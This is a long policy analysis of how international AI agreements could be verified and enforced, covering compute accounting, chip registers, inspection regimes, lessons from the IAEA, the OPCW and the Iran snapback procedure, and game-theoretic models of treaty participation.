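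Whoever re-runs the work has access to the company's weights, data and code. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes re-running it in a mutually verified data centre, whose hardware and software both sides would inspect beforehand. The data centre would report only whether the company's declaration was correct. Scher and Thiergart call for similar infrastructure but acknowledge that it would be hard to achieve.

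Inspectors would not need such a building if they could use a zero-knowledge proof, which could confirm that a stated program had turned certain data into certain weights without revealing either. Generating these proofs still takes far too much computation for frontier models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives benchmarks for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, using artificial data and a single passage of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The researchers added up measurements of individual operations instead of proving a complete training run. Using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one training step for the largest model takes about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 250 billion times as large. Inspectors could ask for proofs of only a random sample of steps, but the gap would still be enormous.

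Even a perfect proof of the declared run does not rule out a second, undeclared one. To do that, inspectors have to account for the data centre's remaining chip-hours. In 90 days, 100,000 chips supply 216 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 6.9 million, or 3.2 per cent. Inspectors who could account for 95 per cent of the hours could therefore still miss a run of that size. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need to account for more than 99.6 per cent.

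Utilisation is a likely source of error. Suppose inspectors believed a job had filled all 216 million hours at 35 per cent utilisation, when the chips had achieved 40 per cent. The job would have needed only 189 million hours, leaving 27 million, enough for almost four runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors therefore need good estimates of how efficiently each kind of work can run.

People who work on a hidden project can reveal what sensors miss, including a site that appears on no register. Inspectors might interview engineers separately and compare their accounts, or an employee might report a violation through a protected channel. If each of a project's 200 employees had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. With 20 employees it would be 18 per cent. In practice, employees' decisions to report are not independent, because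 a government can select loyal staff and threaten their families. Biopreparat, the organisation that developed Soviet biological weapons under civilian cover, employed tens of thousands of people and had run for about 15 years before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described it.

| Method | What it can show | What it may leak | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
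| Attestation | Which software a chip ran, and for how long | Work patterns and anything else in the log | Yes, but not secure enough against a state |
| Network monitoring | Whether traffic matches the declared work | The volume of traffic | As a design |
| Current sensors | When a chip departs from its permitted work | How busy the chips are | As a test on one chip |
| Re-running samples | Whether a declared run took place as described | Weights, data and code, unless the facility is secure | The method does, but rivals share no trusted facility |
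| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a stated program produced certain weights | Little beyond the claim itself | Only far below frontier scale |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Anything that staff know | Anything that staff know | Yes |

### When the figures do not match

Inspectors will find discrepancies even when nobody has cheated. Chips break, training runs fail, and a military customer may refuse to explain what it was doing. If 5 per cent of a data centre's computing time is unexplained, the operator can first produce maintenance records or offer more of its work to be re-run. If this is not enough, inspectors may need to enter the data centre.

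Managed access is inspection under agreed restrictions that shield secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms of their choice, but it must make every reasonable effort to address their concern in another way. In a data centre, inspectors could pick racks at random, match the chips' serial numbers to the register and trace the cables without seeing a screen.

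Inspectors on such a visit would see whether the chips were present and how the operator had connected them, but they probably could not tell what the chips had computed a month earlier. IAEA inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium in dust long after the work has stopped, but a chip may keep no trace of a finished job. Inspectors would have to rely on what the parties recorded at the time, such as hashes, snapshots and sensor readings, so the parties have to install the monitoring before a dispute begins.

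When nobody can resolve a doubt, Scher and colleagues' fallback is to turn the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is much easier to verify than permitted use, because an idle data centre draws little power. But a shutdown would interrupt every legitimate service in the building, so governments would resist using it unless false alarms were rare.

### Why three reports disagree about what is ready

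Three reports published between November 2024 and July 2025 describe most of these methods. They seem to disagree about whether states could verify an AI agreement soon.

Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want an agreement and that well-funded states will try to cheat. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. Most of the methods they describe require years of development, but inspectors with physical access to a data centre can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

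*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers a narrower case, the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. According to the paper, states could probably get around the technical layers until there is much more research and testing, whereas the layers that rely on people need little preparation. By the earlier arithmetic, 3,200 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so the paper's conclusions apply reasonably well to the declaration rule but not to a limit of 10²⁴.

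Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover that work too. From these they conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

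The reports give different timelines mainly because they make different assumptions about how much access states will allow. Verification could begin much sooner if a government let foreign inspectors stand beside its military's chips. Few governments would, for the reasons given in the previous section, so the Oxford assumptions are a safer basis for planning. But the five-year estimate is a judgement about research that has barely started. The 2026 work described above consists of small tests, cost estimates and designs, and does not include a trial in a working data centre with inspectors from rival states. The three reports' agreement that verification is achievable is also weaker evidence than agreement among separate studies would be, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each worked on two of the reports.

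### MIRI's training limits and chip register

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets much stricter limits than the declaration rule. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. The run could use only training methods on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. Inspectors could not take data away, but they would see far more than they could learn from a network tap or a current sensor.

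Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed, which would stop a state from declaring chips broken and keeping them.

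A register that a state updates every 90 days is not enough by itself to enforce the training limit, because a declared data centre with 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Inspectors can use the register to decide where to put their monitoring equipment, which would have to run continuously.

For undeclared chips, the 16-chip threshold leaves some margin. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI estimates two years because it assumes 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format in which the chips run about twice as fast. Inspectors would therefore be looking for clusters well before they were large enough to break the limit in a year. But Scher and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether inspectors could find a site with around 1,000 chips, and that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite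 difficult. They rely on sales records, domestic police and whistleblowers to find the sites that inspectors miss. This could work against a company that hides chips from its government, but is much less convincing when the government itself is hiding them. In that case, the draft relies on foreign intelligence and challenge inspections.

Scher and colleagues chose a strict limit because they do not know how much training compute is dangerous and would rather stop too early. However, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP requires inspectors to find clusters about a hundred times smaller than those satellites reliably detect. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be far easier to check but would allow training runs a thousand times larger.

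### Significant quantities and timeliness

Nuclear inspectors have explicit standards for how much they must detect and how soon. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's timeliness goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

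An AI agreement could copy this structure, but it would have to set the quantity of chips and the detection time together. Eight kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb however long the theft took, whereas the number of chips that matters depends on how long they run. To enforce a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to notice about 9,600 missing chips if they checked the stock once a month, or 800 if they checked once a year. For chips that remain in a declared data centre, the equivalent of the timeliness goal would be days or hours.

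Fissile material is also a more stable target for regulation because physics determines how much of it a bomb needs. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model, and the number falls as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a standard of 800 chips would have to drop to about 30 after three years to cover the same capability.

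A state that diverts plutonium has to remove it from somewhere, so an inspector may find less than the records show. A state can misuse AI chips without moving them, so an inspector who counts them would find none missing. Plutonium also gives off radiation that instruments can detect, and inspectors can sometimes recover diverted material. But if a prohibited training run succeeds, the developer can copy the model's weights within hours, and inspectors who find one copy cannot rule out others.

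Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. A plant that handles plutonium in liquid form can only measure it. If such a plant processed eight tonnes a year with an error of 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Nuclear inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with cameras, seals and other checks, and AI inspectors would have to do the same.

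### Rules on inference, algorithms and weights

A limit on training does not cover what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues think verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. Permitted and prohibited uses can look the same to a sensor, because the difference lies in what the user asked for. Inspectors would need to examine requests and answers, which would expose customers' secrets as well as the operator's. They would also need to know where every copy of the model was running. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence, but that judgment would need to be reviewed with each new generation of models.

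Rules on algorithms would address the improvements that make compute thresholds less effective. Inspectors could check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, but much of the research takes place in people's heads and on small computers. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This would intrude on researchers' lives far more than a chip register would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also acknowledges that published work on how to verify such rules could help people evade them.

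Rules on weights could require developers to keep powerful models inside secure data centres, which would make inference easier to monitor. Such rules come too late for weights that anyone can already download. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them openly released. The draft treaty sets a lower cap on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, to cover these models. On MIRI's own assumptions about speed, 16 chips would reach that figure in 73 days, and the treaty leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. Negotiators would have to lower the 16-chip threshold or accept that inspectors could not check the post-training cap on small clusters.

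## Who inspects, who judges a breach and who responds

The term "enforcement" often covers three separate powers: collecting evidence, finding a violation and imposing consequences. When a data centre's figures do not match its declaration, for example, somebody has to decide whether the state has broken the agreement, and somebody has to respond. Arms agreements distribute these powers in very different ways.

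| Agreement | Who collects evidence | Who finds a violation | Who imposes consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | American and Russian inspectors | Each government for itself | Each government for itself |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA inspectors | The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, by majority vote | The UN Security Council, subject to veto |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors from its own organisation, the OPCW | The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council and the conference of all members | The conference, which can suspend a member's rights, or the Security Council |
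| 2015 Iran deal | IAEA inspectors | Any participant that notified the Security Council | Old UN sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them off |

### Three kinds of inspector

States can inspect each other directly. Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A treaty can create its own inspectorate, such as the OPCW, which has about 100 inspectors. It can also give the work to an existing body. The IAEA had existed for 13 years when the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force, and it now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

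Three preliminary analyses from 2026 used Uppsala University's database of arms agreements to compare how treaties arrange verification. All three came from a research sprint that, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, brought more than 20 teams together online for two days in April.

Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other under 95 per cent of the mechanisms. Institutions, either a treaty's own body or an existing one, carried out inspections under 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties and 4.9 per cent in bilateral ones. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of parties inspecting each other.

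The precedent for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty is weaker than the percentages suggest, though Leklem and Maheshwari consider it strong. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, analyses the same 99 mechanisms and gives some of the underlying counts. The 95 per cent is 58 of 61 mechanisms, and a single detailed treaty between Washington and Moscow can account for many of those. In multilateral agreements, the parties still inspected one another under 53 per cent of the mechanisms, while treaty bodies had 26 per cent and existing bodies 21 per cent. Institutions handle 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which a state requests when it suspects another of cheating, but this counts provisions in treaty texts, whether or not they were ever used.

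The better argument for an institution is that it reduces the number of inspection arrangements when many states take part. If 20 states all inspect one another, they need 380 arrangements, one for each pair of inspector and host, whereas an inspectorate needs 20. With two states the number is two either way, so an agreement between the United States and China could start with mutual inspection and add an inspectorate when other countries joined.

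Mutual inspection within a large group can also let allies shield one another from scrutiny. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limited how many inspections each state had to accept. A friendly government could have used up an ally's quota with inspections that found nothing. The treaty therefore forbids states to use inspections within their own bloc to evade verification (FCDO 1993).

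The CFE treaty also contradicts one of Leklem and Maheshwari's conclusions. They report that all ten clauses in the dataset against interfering with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, are in bilateral treaties. They infer that a multilateral AI treaty with such protection would be novel. Article XV of the CFE treaty contains both, and its ban on concealment exempts only the cover that armed forces normally use in training, maintenance and operations. Article IV of the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) also forbids interference, although states may protect sensitive sites that have nothing to do with the treaty. The count may be right for the dataset, but negotiators of an AI treaty would have two multilateral texts to copy. They would need to be careful with the exceptions, because an operator could hide its cooling equipment from satellites under a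 roof and call that normal practice.

### Scoring the treaties

In the third analysis, *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six variables: the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, how automatically inspections start, provisions on national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover.

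| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention shows that risk and score are only loosely related. Miars and colleagues also conclude that multilateral settings lead to weaker verification, even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

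That conclusion follows partly from the score's weights. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2, while automatic triggers and phase coverage each have 1.5. Inspector independence, which multilateral treaties provide more often, counts for less. The online version lets users change the weights, which is sensible because no single set is correct. Two agreements with high scores also fit the conclusion badly, since the Iran deal had eight participants and Open Skies had more than 30.

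The score measures what negotiators wrote down. In the INF Treaty and the Iran deal, good inspection provisions did not settle who would judge a breach or what would follow. The United States left the INF Treaty, which scored 53.74, after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. It left the Iran deal while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying.

### From uranium traces to the Security Council

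The IAEA's dispute with Iran shows how a suspicion passes through all three stages.

1. From 2019 inspectors found traces of uranium at sites Iran had not declared. Western officials suspected that the traces came from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, which Iran denied having.
2. The agency asked Iran to explain the traces, and its Director General reported the unsatisfactory answers to the Board.
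3. In June 2025 the Board formally found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated with the investigation.
4. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.
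5. The Security Council may now impose sanctions, but Russia and China can veto them.

In February 2006 Russia and China both voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions unanimously that December. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the later referral "an exercise in futility". The procedure was the same, so the difference was that the permanent members no longer agreed.

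The delay matters as much as the veto. In the earlier worked example, mutual restraint survived a detection lag of up to six quarters, measured until other states could act. Iran's case took five quarters just to get from the Board's finding to its referral. Under the same procedure, states in an AI agreement could detect a breach instantly and still respond too late.

States do not have to wait for the Board. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since then, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*, and cannot say what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

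Iran's deputy foreign minister accused Western governments of disrupting verification by force and then using the disruption as a pretext for the resolution. The accusation is self-serving, because the Board had found Iran non-compliant before the attacks, over an investigation that was years old. His complaint about the lost access is fair, though. An attack on an AI data centre could damage verification more, because it could destroy logs and sensor records that may be the only evidence of a violation.

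### The inspection that no state has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state that suspects a breach get an inspection much faster. Under Article IX, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, an on-site inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 council members to go ahead.

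No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection.

One reason a government may not request an inspection is that it would be taking a risk on behalf of everyone else. It has to name a place, which may reveal an intelligence source, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused will claim to be innocent. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure of a violation, and inspectors would find proof in 30 per cent of real cases. A request then has a 24 per cent chance of success. If the government values success at 10 and failure at −4, the expected value of a request is (0.24 × 10) − (0.76 × 4) = −0.64, so it will stay silent even though it is probably right.

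The Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* asks members to try to resolve doubts about compliance among themselves first whenever possible, but this does not limit their right to an inspection.

Leklem and Maheshwari add that states do not use challenge inspections against a violator with a great-power patron. In Syria's case, Russia could not have blocked an inspection by itself, but it could block punishment by the Security Council. An accuser therefore had to expect that even a successful inspection might change nothing.

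The OPCW also had other ways to investigate Syria. Its director-general can start an inquiry into serious allegations of chemical attacks, and a team can deploy in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). The lack of challenge inspections is therefore not a complete failure of the system. But these inquiries follow an alleged attack, whereas a challenge inspection could find a stockpile before anyone uses it.

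A week after a chemical attack in Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. An inspection would at least have shown whether the procedure worked against a hostile host state.

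In April 2020 OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls this the first time that the organisation's staff had formally charged a member with a violation. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to put matters right. The conference imposed a modest penalty in April 2021, four years after the attacks, by suspending Syria's voting rights. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent for challenge inspections and to write down which rights a violator would lose.

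### How snapback avoided a veto, and what stopped it afterwards

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal knew that Russia or China might later protect Iran. New UN sanctions need nine votes in the Security Council and no veto, so the negotiators designed a procedure called snapback that could restore the old sanctions without a vote in favor. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing Iran's relief from sanctions. If it did not, the old sanctions returned. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back, even if Russia or China objected.

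Snapback thus let one state both find a violation and trigger the consequences. Britain's representative told the Council on 19 September 2025 that the procedure required only a notification of what a participant *believed* to be serious non-performance. Because no independent body had to confirm it, snapback was fast but easy to attack as one-sided.

Britain, France and Germany triggered it that August. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records 4 votes for continuing relief, 9 against and 2 abstentions, so the resolution failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

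Russia and China then refused to recognise the sanctions. They argued that the Western states had lost the right to use snapback by breaking the deal themselves, and that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when the Council's resolution on the deal expired. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that in March 2026 both countries still objected to the Council discussing the matter.

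Russia and China also stopped the practical work of monitoring UN sanctions on Iran. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee has no chair and cannot operate, and that in April the two countries rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that was to monitor violations. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members supported it. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions that Western governments could run a replacement outside the UN, like the one set up after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea.

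Snapback therefore worked as its designers intended, but only for the decision to restore sanctions. Each later step, from choosing a chairman to renewing a mandate, needed somebody's agreement. As a result, some governments enforced the sanctions and others treated them as void. There is also little sign that snapback improved verification in Iran, though the war makes its effect hard to isolate.

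### Automatic triggers and graduated responses for AI

Leklem and Maheshwari propose that an AI agreement use a global network to monitor power-grid data, chip exports, the use of cloud services, and readings that companies volunteer. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically start an inspection, so inspections would not depend on one government being willing to accuse another.

This would work best at declared data centres. A hidden site has no agreed sensors, and its government controls the local electricity records. Finding hidden sites would still require challenge inspections based on foreign intelligence, which are politically difficult. Challenge inspections are also slow by the standards of AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before giving them access to the site. In that time, 100,000 chips at 40 per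 cent utilisation could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the declaration rule's threshold.

False alarms are the other weakness. If software checked 500 data centres once a week and 1 per cent of the checks gave a false alarm, there would be 260 false alarms a year. If each led to a visit, operators would soon hate the system and inspectors would expect to find nothing. If the operator first had to explain the anomaly and then let inspectors re-run a sample of the work, and each step resolved 90 per cent of the remaining false alarms, there would be fewer than three unnecessary visits a year. But this filtering would also screen out some real violations. If the software and the two steps each recognised 90 per cent of the real violations that reached them, only 73 per cent of all violations would lead to a visit.

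Consequences could rise in the same gradual way. The test-ban treaty offers part of a model, since its council can ask a state to correct a problem by a set date, then notify all members, then take the matter to a conference. A version for AI might look like this, with deadlines chosen only for illustration:

| What has happened | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors record unexplained computing | Nobody; the step is automatic | The operator has three days to explain |
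| The explanation is inadequate | The inspectorate | Inspectors re-run samples and visit; large training runs at the site stop |
| The visit does not resolve the doubt | A council majority, without the accused state's vote | Members stop delivering AI chips to the state |
| The state refuses access, or inspectors confirm a serious breach | Each party for itself | Other parties may lift their own limits |

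The last step provides most of the deterrence, because it permits the renewed race that a potential cheat is supposed to fear, and no veto can block it. It could also destroy the agreement over a mistake, so an automatic alarm alone should never trigger it. Stopping chip deliveries would be a weaker penalty. It would hurt a country that imports its chips, but do much less harm to the United States, whose companies design most of them, or to China once its own supply chain matures. Given the experience with Iran, exporting states would be wise to pass the necessary laws and appoint the necessary people before any dispute arises.

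The accused also needs the right to contest a finding. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay from another sprint team, describes Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi's coding of 128 agreements from the Uppsala database. In those agreements, monitoring powers and reporting burdens rise almost together, while this right lags behind. A wrongly accused AI company could lose weeks of computing, so an appeal would need to be as quick as the accusation. One way to handle an appeal would be to repeat the disputed sample in front of the operator's own experts.

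### Whether AI needs its own inspectorate

Leklem and Maheshwari argue for creating a new organisation rather than giving the work to the IAEA. They would copy the OPCW's dealings with industry and the test-ban organisation's continuous monitoring. Their stated reason is that bilateral exchanges will not be enough once AI is global. They also point out that AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector can often check whether a banned substance is present. That difference favours a new body if the treaty limits capabilities. Under a compute threshold, much of the work would be counting chips, checking seals and comparing logs. The IAEA's working practices would be useful for this, even if its staff needed new training.

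A common objection to an AI inspectorate is that it could not match industry pay. Leklem and Maheshwari estimate, without giving a source, that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior frontier AI engineers $500,000 to $3 million. Pay alone should not rule out an inspectorate, since 200 specialists at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, about the price of 6,400 H100-class chips. Independence is the harder problem, because an inspector who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason not to offend it. The OPCW already loses experienced staff because it requires them to leave after seven years, and in AI the same rule would also send inspectors straight back to the industry they had inspected.

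Speed is a more serious objection. The chemical convention's inspection rules have largely held since 1997, but Leklem and Maheshwari put the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international bodies can write rules. Negotiators could reduce the problem by keeping technical detail out of the treaty. Under the test-ban treaty, for example, the secretariat can change its operational manuals with the Executive Council's approval, without a new round of ratification. The thresholds would still be political, and governments would resist letting officials set them.

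Chennery and colleagues prefer to begin with governments overseeing their own AI laboratories and to prepare an international inspectorate for later. National oversight is more achievable, and a state cannot report on companies it does not monitor. But it gives a rival very little assurance, because the rival would have to trust reports from the government it suspects. The dataset is also of little use here, since it covers agreements between states.

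The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty suggests that international work on AI could begin before an agreement is in force. The treaty itself is not in force, but its preparatory commission has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring facilities, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Governments received the data and drew their own conclusions. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

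## Which states an agreement needs, and what brings them in

The number of members is a poor guide to what an agreement can achieve. More than 170 states have ratified the nuclear test-ban treaty, but it is still not in force, because its negotiators named 44 states with nuclear reactors and required all of them to ratify. At the end of 2023, nine of those ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia had withdrawn its ratification that year.

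A coalition is effective if its members can together deliver the promised result. SALT I had only two members, but they could freeze the Soviet-American balance because no other state had enough missiles to upset it. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Stable coalitions can be ineffective, since a treaty under which nobody does anything is always stable, as Boucher and Bramoullé (2010) point out in *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty*.

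### Barrett's model of a self-enforcing treaty

When one country holds back from dangerous AI development, other countries become safer whether or not they hold back too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this tempts countries to free-ride, since they benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but prefer to keep their own advantages.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) found that because of free-riding, treaties without an outside enforcer can achieve little when many countries share the problem. In a simple version of his model with 20 identical states, each state that restrains itself loses 4.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state would act alone, because it would lose 4.5 to gain 1. If all 20 acted, each would gain 20 and lose 4.5, leaving it 15.5 better off.

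1. The members of a coalition decide together whether to act. Four members would each receive 4 and pay 4.5, so they do nothing. Five members would each receive 5 and pay 4.5, so they act and each nets 0.5.
2. If one of the five leaves, the other four stop acting, and the state that left loses its 0.5. No member wants to leave.
3. An outsider receives 5 and pays nothing. If it joined, six states would act and it would net 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. It stays out.

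The stable coalition therefore has five members. Together the 20 states gain 77.5, a quarter of the 310 they would gain if all of them took part. Participation is highest when states have the least to gain from cooperating. If restraint cost 18.5, the stable coalition would have 19 members, but full cooperation would gain the states only 30 in total.

A state that joins gives up 4.5 and gains 1 from its own restraint, so a penalty of at least 3.5 on outsiders removes the advantage of staying out and brings every state in.

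Punishing outsiders also hurts the states that do it. Suppose each member loses 0.3 for every outsider it punishes. Five members facing 15 outsiders would each lose 4.5 to protect a gain of 0.5, so no outsider would believe the threat. With nine members and 11 outsiders, each member would lose 3.3 out of a gain of 4.5, so the members would still come out ahead if they carried out the threat. The first nine members therefore need some other reason to join.

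The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, brought countries in by threatening to restrict trade with outsiders. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, thinks the threat was credible mainly because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty (leakage), which gave members their own reasons to block imports. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* finds the same positive feedback in MARPOL, an agreement on pollution from ships, where each new member increases the pressure on the rest to join. Ships that meet MARPOL's specifications now carry over 99 per cent of the world's oil.

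Members can also offer benefits. Issue linkage means tying participation to benefits or penalties in another field. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) explains that linkage can offset free-riding if members can withhold the benefit from outsiders. In the example, a trade deal worth 3.5 to each member would have the same effect as the penalty.

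Another device is a clause that keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice show in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* that states may adopt such a clause even though they would like to free-ride. If the treaty in the example needed all 20 states, any state that refused would lose its own gain of 15.5, so each would sign. But if one state refused, the other 19 could still gain 14.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead, and a state might refuse because it expected them to. The test-ban treaty has had the opposite problem, since its members have kept to the clause and the treaty has not entered into force.

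Barrett adds that a government can escape its duties by withdrawing, so an agreement has to deter withdrawal before it can deter cheating. He infers that a threat strong enough to keep states in will also make them comply. This seems right for visible violations, but a secret training run is different because the cheating state keeps the benefits of membership until someone finds out.

### When one state can undo the benefit

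In Barrett's example each state's restraint is useful by itself. In the eradication of smallpox, by contrast, the world could stop vaccinating only after the last natural chain of infection had ended, in Somalia in 1977, because an outbreak anywhere could have spread again. A review of Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* calls such cases weakest-link goods, which need the cooperation of every country.

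Suppose each of the 20 states receives 20 if all of them restrain themselves, and nothing if any state does not. Restraint still reduces each state's payoff by 4.5. No state can free-ride, because staying out would eliminate its own benefit too. A state that trusts the other 19 to restrain themselves gains 15.5 by joining, so it needs no penalty to join.

That trust has to be very high. If each of the other 19 is 95 per cent likely to restrain itself, independently of the rest, there is a 38 per cent chance that all of them will. The expected benefit is then about 7.5, still more than the cost. At 92 per cent, the chance falls to 21 per cent and the expected benefit to 4.1, so restraint is no longer worthwhile.

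Each state also holds a veto, so the last one to join could demand almost all of the 294.5 that the other 19 together stand to gain. A state that expected to win a race might refuse any offer.

A partial coalition is worth having against some AI dangers. If fewer companies release models that help with cyberattacks, for example, there should be fewer attacks. But an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone, whichever country built it, and MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out the sacrifices of every member. A halt to superintelligence is therefore a weakest-link problem, in which success depends on the least compliant of the states that could build one.

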